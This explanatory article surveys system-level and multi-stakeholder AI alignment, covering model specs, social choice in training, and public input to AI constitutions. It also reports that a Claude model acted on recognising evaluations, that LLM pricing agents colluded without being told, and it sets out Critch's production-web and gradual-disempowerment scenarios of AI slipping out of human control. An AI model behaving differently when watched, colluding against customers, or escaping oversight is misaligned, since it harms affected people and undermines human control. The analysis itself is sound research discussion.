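# Research agendas for aligning whole sociotechnical systems rather than single AI models

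## What it means to align a system rather than a model

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence act as people want it to. Most work in the field, called single-model alignment here, examines whether a single AI model does what its developer or user intends, or what a written specification requires. System-level alignment is concerned with whether the joint behaviour of many AI systems, the people who use them and the institutions around them serves the people it affects. Its advocates hold that models that behave well individually can still produce a bad result together, much as careful drivers can still create a traffic jam.

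### How laboratories align a single model

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts by learning to predict text. This makes it fluent but doesn't make it helpful or safe, so developers train it further. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

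Comparisons of this kind leave the intended behaviour implicit, but developers now also write it down. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. When it published the current version in January 2026, Anthropic explained that Claude uses the text to generate training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers, which the company can use to train later models.

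OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI (2024) released the first draft that May so that people could discuss the practical choices behind a model's behaviour. The version of 29 October 2026 rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation and means more by it than literal obedience. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the document. A model helping someone compare job offers may draw on that person's earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, provided it shows the assumption and lets the person correct it.

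OpenAI uses a "chain of command" to settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build on the model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within whatever the developers allow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no developer or user can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule applies when a user asks for help making a bomb. Avoiding abuse is a default, so a user who asks the model for a roast should generally get one.

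The Spec also limits how far a model should look beyond the people instructing it. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It reasons that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. The October revision also lets users explicitly override the requirement to control side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted that change but acknowledged that it may make little practical difference.

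Developers who write down how a model should behave still need to check that it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models it released in September covers tests of dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, of responses to harmful requests, and of the risk from misaligned behaviour. It puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Such tests are less informative when a model recognises them. In Anthropic's audits of its later model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to link a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes that figure from the company's own report and objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's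 behaviour. For models already in use, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring of the company's internal use, along with isolated computing environments and filters that block some actions.

All these methods focus on one model and the people who instruct it. OpenAI says that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and that wider social disruption is covered by a separate programme called AI resilience.

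### Principals, externalities and institutions

The vocabulary for what lies beyond that boundary comes largely from economics. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf someone or something else, the agent, acts. Problems arise when their goals differ or when one knows things the other does not. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) adds that problems also arise with AI because several groups with conflicting values may have a claim on the same system. Even a system that performs almost perfectly and openly can serve one group at the expense of others.

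Laboratories use "principal" more narrowly. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the principals are Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and users. Claude should give weight to other people's interests but does not act on their behalf. For instance, an agent negotiating for someone should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing their interests.

Decisions made within the relationship can therefore create externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who had no part in the decision. Pollution is the textbook case. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger extends the idea to human extinction by imagining a developer who stands to make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With roughly eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, and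 the market doesn't make the developer pay for them.

A sociotechnical system is technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that shape its use. It can include institutions, which are lasting sets of rules, roles and sanctions that shape behaviour, such as markets, courts and companies. Peli Grietzer (2024), writing for the research organisation AI Objectives Institute, gives the example of systems built on language models. Their effects depend on the underlying model and its training, but also on the prompts and plug-ins around it, the interface and users' habits.

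Many researchers use "sociotechnical" more narrowly. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 language-technology papers in which "sociotechnical alignment" concerns socially desirable behaviour by a model, such as avoiding toxic or biased language. A model could meet every such standard and still contribute to a harmful system. The meaning of "alignment" is also unsettled. Grietzer counts six different problems that people call the alignment problem, including preventing a takeover by AI agents, getting AI to solve tasks as specified, and securing good long-term outcomes for society.

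### Four cases of delegation

Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to machines. It sorts cases by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, and the name of each case gives the number of humans first.

- Single/single: one stakeholder delegates to one system, as when a writer asks a chatbot to edit a letter.
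- Single/multi: one stakeholder delegates to several systems, as when an engineer runs a team of coding agents.
- Multi/single: several stakeholders delegate to one system, as when a city's departments share one planning tool.
- Multi/multi: several stakeholders delegate to several systems, as when rival firms each send an agent into the same market.

A "single stakeholder" may be an institution if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger do not specify when an institution is that united.

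They also argue that the single/single case does not last. Once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also profit by selling copies, and rival research groups have reason to reproduce what it does. Success in the single/single case therefore tends to lead to a situation with many parties and many systems. By their account, most technical safety research up to 2020 had dealt only with the single/single case.

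### Four landlords and their pricing agents

An invented example shows what the multi/multi case adds. Four landlords own all the rental flats in a small town. Each owns 100 identical flats and spends $800 a month to run each one that is let. Each landlord has an AI agent instructed to earn as much as possible over the coming years, obey the law, and not contact the other landlords. The agents can see one another's advertised rents, which move in steps of $50. At a rent of $1,300, tenants take 320 flats, and each $50 off brings in eight more households. Above $1,300, tenants leave for the next town. A landlord who charges less than all the others fills all 100 of their flats.

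| Rent that all four charge | Flats each landlord lets | Monthly profit of each | Monthly profit of one who alone cuts by $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,300 | 80 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| $1,250 | 82 | $36,900 | $40,000 |
| $1,200 | 84 | $33,600 | $35,000 |
| $1,150 | 86 | $30,100 | $30,000 |

Landlords who looked only a month ahead would undercut one another down to $1,150, where a further cut stops paying. The agents look further ahead, and each has learned from past rents that the others match any cut within a month. Cutting the rent from $1,300 to $1,250 would earn an agent's landlord an extra $5,000 in the first month but, with all four at the lower rent, lose $3,100 every month after that. By the end of the third month, the cut would have lost more than it gained, so no agent makes it and the rent stays at $1,300.

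Each of the 320 households now renting pays $150 a month more than it would at a rent of $1,150, a total of $48,000, and another 24 households go without a flat in the town. The landlords gain only $39,600, because more of their flats are empty.

This is a multi/multi case, although to each landlord it looks like single/single delegation that works perfectly. If all four rented the same software from one company, it would start to look like multi/single, and Critch and Krueger accept that both descriptions of such an arrangement can be useful. The tenants aren't counted, because they delegate nothing to anyone.

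Making the agents more obedient cannot help the tenants, because every agent already does exactly what its owner wants. If one agent had a fault that made it keep cutting the rent whatever the others did, its owner would lose money and tenants would gain. An engineer who repaired the fault would improve that agent's alignment and push rents back up. An agent that held rents down for the tenants' sake would be working for someone other than its owner. That may be desirable, but it requires giving the agent a different aim, not matching it more closely to the owner's wishes.

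Simulated markets show that language models can behave similarly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that LLM pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly because of worry about price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this "autonomous algorithmic collusion" because nobody had told the agents to collude. However, in the experiment behind *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), where models from four different providers set prices in a market with four firms, a single participant could determine the level of prices or their stability. A model's disposition can therefore matter a good deal to customers even where its obedience makes no difference.

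### Three claims that need separate evidence

The example of the landlords' town supports the claim that single-model alignment is insufficient. Writers on the subject often conflate this claim with two others, that system-level work deserves more resources now and that such work can succeed. A person can accept any one of the three and doubt the others without contradiction.

The claim that aligning single models is insufficient is the easiest to establish, because it needs only one sound counterexample. Critch's "production web", a story about automated companies that slip out of human control, has the same structure as the landlord example, but at the scale of an economy. Krueger reaches the same conclusion by asking what would happen if AI worked as intended. If it served every user, it would be as if everyone woke up a thousand times cleverer, and existing laws and norms would probably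 fail as people found ways around them. If it served only its developer, one company would hold extreme power. These arguments don't make single-model alignment unnecessary. Grietzer notes that a company can put its profit motive into an advanced AI only if the AI is at least minimally controllable.

Whether system-level work already deserves more resources depends on timing and on how well people would cope without it. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view that people with powerful, obedient AI would coordinate by ordinary political means. Its supporters can point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, which governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Pessimists can cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms made the American stock market suddenly plunge.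 Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view is right, and recommend working on multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world needs the answers. Many alignment researchers would still put single models first, because they think nobody can build a safe system out of models that don't reliably do what their developers intend.

Success is harder still, since people can understand a harm thoroughly and fail to stop it. Krueger compares the problem to climate change, which remains unsolved even though scientists have agreed about it for roughly 40 years. The pricing experiments suggest one practical obstacle. Fish and colleagues found that innocuous-looking phrases in an agent's instructions substantially changed how far prices rose, so a regulator who searched those instructions for an order to collude could easily find nothing to object to.

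The system-level agendas also differ in what they would change. In the landlords' town, some would change the target, so that the agents give weight to tenants as well as owners. Others would keep the target and change the rules, perhaps by limiting how fast an agent may respond to a rival's rent. Wider reforms would change the society around the market, including who owns housing and how much of it the town builds. "Full-stack alignment" proposes changing AI systems and institutions together. Research on cooperative AI focuses on the agents and how they deal with one another. In that research, the choice of whom to help matters a great deal, because better cooperation among the four pricing agents would only hold the rent at $1,300 more firmly.

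## Aligning AI with many stakeholders at once

The tenants in the landlords' town had no say in what any pricing agent did, because each agent worked only for its owner. Multi-stakeholder alignment concerns AI systems on which people or groups with different interests have a claim. Its advocates think single-model work skips the prior question of whom AI should be aligned with. Developers accept that this question is open. OpenAI researchers who trained models to have beneficial traits in 2026 wrote that deciding which values AI should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input".

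Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* sets out 29 research directions without ranking them. Some of these address systems shared by several stakeholders. Critch and Krueger decline to define AI that benefits all of humanity, because people's preferences are ill-defined, changeable and often opposed. They think agreement on avoiding extinction might be easier to reach.

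### Critch's ranking of research areas

Five months later, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gave ten existing fields scores out of ten for how much they would help prevent risks on the scale of human extinction and for how neglected they were.

| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
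| Accountability | Holding people and companies responsible for what their systems do | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | Preventing unfair decisions by learning systems | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
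| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended harm during a task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to new conditions | Coping with situations unlike the training data | 1 | 3 | 1 |

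The neglect scores mostly reflect commercial demand. Companies can't sell products that fail in unfamiliar conditions, and advertisers have long paid for better models of consumers, so research on robustness and preference learning grows without help from people worried about extinction. Agent foundations had no similar commercial demand, and Critch estimated that about half the world's progress in it came from one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

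The helpfulness marks rest on an argument about regulation. Governments rarely demand what looks technically impossible, and a company can more easily dismiss a demand when the method for meeting it is ten years away than when it is one year away. Developing the method early therefore makes the demand harder to refuse. Critch saw fairness and interpretability as answers to existing demands, and social choice as the answer to a future one. He reasoned that once companies can align powerful systems with individual customers, they will sell them widely. The economy will then move too fast for people to monitor, and society will need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. Critch thought it a terrible idea to let future AI decide which principles those algorithms enforce, because people would have no way to check its answers.

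By the same reasoning, progress on single-model alignment could do harm by bringing forward the deployment of powerful systems and leaving less time for treaties. Critch calls all the marks entirely subjective. They also don't simply rise with the number of stakeholders, because interpretability, which he classes as single/single, shares the top mark.

### A vote that runs in a circle

Computational social choice starts from a difficulty that appears as soon as three groups disagree about three options. Suppose a company asks the public how its model should handle questions about extreme fasting. Policy A is to answer plainly, B is to answer with a warning, and C is to decline. The public splits into three equal groups:

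- People who want information rank the policies A, B, C.
- People who worry about harm rank them B, C, A.
- People who would rather the model declined, but find warnings patronising, rank them C, A, B.

Two thirds of the public prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular. Whichever policy the company adopts, two thirds of the public would prefer a specific alternative. Voting in rounds doesn't help, because whoever sets the order of the votes picks the policy. If the company puts A against B and then the winner against C, it ends up with C. Starting with B against C produces A, and starting with C against A produces B.

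The choice of voting rule can matter just as much. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known, respectable rules produce three different winners. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. An instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. In head-to-head votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest of these majorities, A's over B, and B wins.

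### What social choice theory rules out

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its most famous result, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow asked for four things:

- The rule works whatever rankings people hold.
- It always produces a complete ranking that doesn't run in a circle.
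- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two, whatever they think of C.

Only a dictatorship meets all four, meaning that one person's preferences always prevail.

This still leaves many options. The usual response is to give up the last condition, and all three rules in the 23-voter example do so without making anyone a dictator. Arrow's proof also applies only to rankings. If the company knew that the third group barely cared about fasting while the second cared a great deal, it would have grounds for choosing B, but it would need a way to compare strength of feeling between people.

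A company could also choose at random. A "maximal lottery" sets the odds so that, on average, no other option or mix of options would beat it in a majority vote. In the fasting case, it gives each policy a one-third chance. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it. The drawback is that two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

People can also game the rule. Suppose three raters score a response out of ten, and their honest scores are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5. If the first rater reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to what that rater wanted. The median stays at 6 either way, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating in this case. In general, no reasonable rule for choosing among three or more options can prevent all such gaming.

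### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Developers who never hold a vote still combine preferences, because reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces many raters' comparisons to one score per answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which voting rule this amounts to. The standard method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer y to answer z depends on the gap between their scores, r(y) and r(z):

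P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Training fits scores to the recorded comparisons. With unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the score each answer can receive, the best-fitting scores rank answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted rate of wins against a random alternative equals its actual rate. The predicted rate rises with the fitted score, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher fitted score.

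In the fasting case all three policies tie, so training would not change the model's behaviour. More generally, the Borda count favours answers that nobody much minds over answers that some people love and others hate, which may partly explain why trained models sound bland.

It is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, and then a paraphrase of B is added that everyone likes slightly less than B. A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins although no one has changed their mind. Language models constantly produce such paraphrases. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues review, fix this by giving less weight to answers that are close to many others, but a developer still has to decide when two answers count as close.

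In practice, reward models have to generalise to answers nobody has rated, so they can't score each answer independently. As a result, standard training can violate even Arrow's mildest condition by scoring one answer above another that every rater prefers. Reward models also can't distinguish an indifferent public from one split between two passionate camps if each person rates only one comparison. Two comparisons per person are enough under fairly mild assumptions, so asking each rater for slightly more may help more than hiring more raters.

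Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose openly the rule for combining people's judgments. In one proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before a reward model learns from them. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how people with given characteristics would rate an answer, and the developer would combine the predictions for a sample that mirrors the affected population. Developers could run this simulated vote each time a user asks something. They would recruit raters by the methods used for citizens' assemblies. A simulated vote is only as reliable as its predictions, however, and members of the public don't cast the votes themselves.

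### Asking the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the best-known early experiment with real people in 2023. They asked about 1,000 American adults to suggest principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions, then trained a model on a constitution drawn from the results. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues compared this model with one trained on a standard constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing.

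So public input need not make a model worse. It is harder to say whether the constitution represented the public. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process offers no formal guarantees, and recommends choosing principles as if electing several winners, since theorists already have fairness tests for such elections. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the model applied the same principles to everyone, including users who disagreed with some or all of them.

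OpenAI funded similar experiments under the name Democratic Inputs to AI. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the experiments ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, bias in who took part, and difficulty combining views on polarising issues.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with a third of the participants living in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI drafted changes to the Spec based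 on these disagreements, adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest.

The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public consent than it looks. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have matched the participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI also picked the prompts, required participants to read English, and didn't check the final proposals with them. Its staff decided what to adopt and were less likely to change rules higher in the chain of command.

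In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons behind such rankings, which are also the focus of the "moral graphs" in full-stack alignment. Their dataset pairs contested prompts with explicit, crowdsourced criteria, so anyone can inspect why people preferred an answer. Scores built from these criteria also predicted human rankings that were not used to build them.

A more ambitious design would make consultation permanent. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for national AI models, with Denmark as the example. A deliberative body would mark each provision of the constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement over it survives informed discussion, belongs to a recognisable constituency, and concerns values rather than facts. The constitution keeps the minority's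 wording of a contested provision beside the majority's, with equal standing. When asked about fasting, for example, a model might present both views, follow the majority's by default, or pass the question to a person. In a computer simulation, the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith.

### Measuring who disagrees with whom

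An average such as OpenAI's 80% doesn't show who disagrees with whom, or about what. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model of public controversy, or "contention", to measure this. It defines misalignment on a given topic as the probability that two agents picked at random, human or AI, hold incompatible goals. If every goal excludes every other, this probability depends only on the sizes of the groups that hold each goal. It equals the product of two groups' sizes, summed over every pair of groups, doubled, and divided by N(N − 1), where N is the number of agents.

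If 30 people are split equally over the three fasting policies, each pair of groups contributes 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, for a total of 600, and the score is 600 / (30 × 29), or about 0.69. In a very large population it would be two thirds. Adding an AI system that pursues any one group's policy leaves the score at about 0.69, whichever group it serves. The measure shows how divided a population is, but it doesn't help a developer decide whom to serve. In its basic form, it also counts an AI system with millions of users as one agent among many.

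The full version lets goals conflict partially, weights them by their importance to each agent, and averages across topics. Kierans and colleagues apply it to a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. Misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit and the system's goal is the largest possible bill, but the chance that any two of these goals conflict is 0.1. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, and the chance of conflict with the system's goal is 0.9. Kierans and colleagues chose the weights and degrees of conflict themselves, so the figures illustrate the method rather than describe a real shop.

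Averaging across topics can hide a serious conflict on one of them, as in the paper's other case, where a self-driving car suddenly meets a pedestrian. The topics are eight kinds of traffic incident. The pedestrian's concern about being hit has a weight of 0.99, but none of the other concerns exceeds 0.15. The overall score therefore stays low at almost any mix of cars and pedestrians, even if their goals conflict completely. Anyone using the measure for safety would want to see the score for each topic.

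### Who designs the procedure?

Critics of this approach can argue that a fair procedure only moves the dispute about values into the design of the procedure. The example of the 23 voters supports this, since the choice of rule determined the winner. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, which options people see and when a minority is large enough to matter. Beltoft and colleagues concede the point, citing the political theorist Jon Elster's argument that the authority needed to make the founding of a constitution legitimate cannot exist beforehand.

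They reply that legitimacy doesn't require a neutral starting point. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they hold that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. Designers can work towards that by disclosing who they are, who gave them the job and who they answer to, and by keeping the result open to revision. Written dissent also helps, because if one constituency's position ends up as the minority text in version after version, outsiders can notice and ask whether someone has captured the process. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because a country without its own constitution for AI gets the values of whichever company built the model.

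This seems a good answer for a public body that citizens can replace, but it is weaker for a company that may ignore what it hears. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 distinction between consulting citizens and giving them power over the decision. By that standard, OpenAI's survey was consultation. The objection also applies to Beltoft and colleagues' own simulation, which assumes a deliberative body in which three quarters of the members act in good faith, even though people would fight over how those members are selected.

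### Fair models among other models

One way to avoid aggregation is to build a separate system for each group. Conitzer and colleagues warn that these systems may have to interact with one another, and may come into conflict if their goals differ.

A related weakness of a single model that everyone accepts is that its owner may earn more by replacing it. Suppose the landlords and tenants of the small town wrote a constitution together, and a pricing agent that followed it charged $1,150. A landlord who used this agent would earn $35,000 a month at most, with every flat full, compared with $40,000 when all four charge $1,300. The agent would be fair to everyone in the town, but its owner would have a financial incentive of $5,000 a month to replace it.

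## Harm from processes that no single agent intends

The landlord who could earn $5,000 a month more by replacing a fair pricing agent is under pressure to do so. A new owner would face the same pressure, as would one who bought the agent from a different company. Some researchers conclude that alignment should target the whole process, such as a market or an arms race, rather than any single agent, because the process keeps producing the same result whoever takes part.

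### The production web

Andrew Critch set out this view in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several powerful parties act at once. The post contains several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine is the cause.

In the best-known scenario, the production web, researchers publish a way to combine language skills with planning, and competing firms turn it into software that helps managers run companies. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff, and even resolve conflicts, without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, including some chief executives. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, which pushes others to use it.

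The most automated companies make deals fastest. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another, and robotic manufacturers join them. One company develops an automated software engineer that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and this web of companies can run without anything from outside. Each company aims, loosely speaking, to produce as much as possible. Its exact aims are encoded in a vast set of numbers from the software's early training, which nobody can interpret.

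People do well at first, because goods become very cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until humans can no longer survive.

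In Critch's account, a company could end up like this even if its software obeys the board. Each board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check the software's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to carry on without them, even after the software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does.

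Critch varies the story to show how little the details matter:

| Version | What happens differently |
|---|---|
| 1a | Management software comes first, as above |
| 1b | Coding software comes first and later produces software managers |
| 1c | Some banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and stricter countries give way or lose significance |
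| 1d | Software organisations that trade in a new digital currency take over much faster, with factories spreading across the Earth from the second year |

All four versions end in extinction. Critch chose the endings, so the fact that they match illustrates the idea but is not evidence that a real economy would behave this way.

### Why fixing one participant changes little

Critch calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means the process recovers from disturbances, and "agent-agnostic" means it doesn't much matter who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than keeping one friend away from the restaurant.

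A process is usually robust because a control loop corrects departures from its course, as a thermostat does for room temperature. In the production web, competition is that loop. Suppose half the companies in an economy, measured by size, keep people in charge and grow by 2% a year, while the automated half grows by 10%. After 30 years, the human-run companies' share of the economy has fallen from 50% to 9%, although none of them has changed its policy. If a single automated company brought its managers back, it would join the group whose share is shrinking, and the other automated companies would keep growing.

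The result depends heavily on the gap between the growth rates. If human control reduced growth only from 10% to 9.9%, the human-run companies would still have 49% of the economy after 30 years. Critch expects companies that care only about acquiring resources to gain a large advantage early on. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to him, estimated that preserving human values would put companies at very little disadvantage. Nobody has measured this disadvantage for an economy run largely by AI.

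Critch sees two ways to intervene and thinks both are probably necessary. One is to give every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch admits that researchers still have to work out what "tolerable" means in each industry.

The same choice arises in another of the stories, in which two countries each build a system to detect attacks and promise all-out retaliation. A false alarm starts a war that kills everyone, whether a machine launches the weapons or a person launches them on the machine's advice. Better detectors would make the accident less likely, while a less hostile relationship between the countries would make a false alarm less dangerous. Critch also points out that some robust processes protect people, such as the routines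 that keep high-reliability organisations running safely.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The production web is a story about companies. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about economies, states and cultures together. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces the labour and participation that institutions depend on, and it can happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner.

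The argument starts from the claim that these institutions now serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people to keep going. A company can't run without workers, an army can't fight without soldiers, and a song dies out if nobody wants to sing it. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

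*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing. If it isn't, the decline may have started long before AI. That would make the present a worse starting point, but people could still lose the influence they have left. The argument about gradual disempowerment needs only the modest claim that institutions would treat people worse if they could do without people.

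AI could remove the need for people because it can take over thinking as well as physical work, and organisations that use it may outcompete those that don't. This could start before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, such work could spread while people are still nominally doing it.

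*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. This is a real gap, because a society losing its jobs and political voice might become too unstable to keep building data centres. However, an interruption would only delay these scenarios unless it lasted or led to new rules.

As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them. Workers without wages have little to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those workers want, and people whose work isn't needed can't gain leverage by striking. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as media that hold attention at the expense of sleep, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

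Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence over the economy, politics or culture, they become less able to defend their position in the other two. This would make it harder for them to protect their economic position through politics, or their political position through culture. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which helps them replace more workers.

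*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It cites social media algorithms as proof that AI can already radicalise politics and shift elections. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests. When Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, they found no significant effect on political polarisation. The experiment couldn't detect slower changes across a whole society, which matter most here.

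The final claim is that the loss could become irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this more precise by requiring that people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone doesn't meet that test, since people depend on electricity grids without being ruled by them. A society that relied on AI for most decisions could keep the skills and legal powers to take those decisions back. Many alignment researchers also reply that aligned AI would warn its users and help them resist.

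### Would a state that doesn't need its citizens still answer to them?

Democracy is a hard case for the argument because everyone's vote counts equally, however useful they are. It is unclear whether elections would still constrain a government that no longer needed voters' taxes or labour.

A hypothetical government collects $80 billion a year from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on AI companies. Diverting electricity from homes and ordinary businesses to data centres would cut wages by 5% and raise AI companies' profits by 10%, so the government would lose $4 billion and gain $2 billion. If the two sources of income were reversed, it would lose $1 billion and gain $8 billion from the same decision. The government would then gain financially from a policy that hurts wage earners, even though no politician had become more selfish.

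Voters could still remove the government, provided it accepted the result. At present it needs people to count the ballots and guard the ministries, and those people can refuse an unlawful order. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers sent to suppress protests joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Replacing such people with machines that obeyed the government would remove that check, though machines that obeyed the law might strengthen it.

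Some historical evidence supports the idea that governments listen to people they need. Many European states extended schooling and the vote as they came to rely on mass armies, broad taxation and educated workers. Rentier states, by contrast, get their income from oil or other resources and need little from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democratic government.

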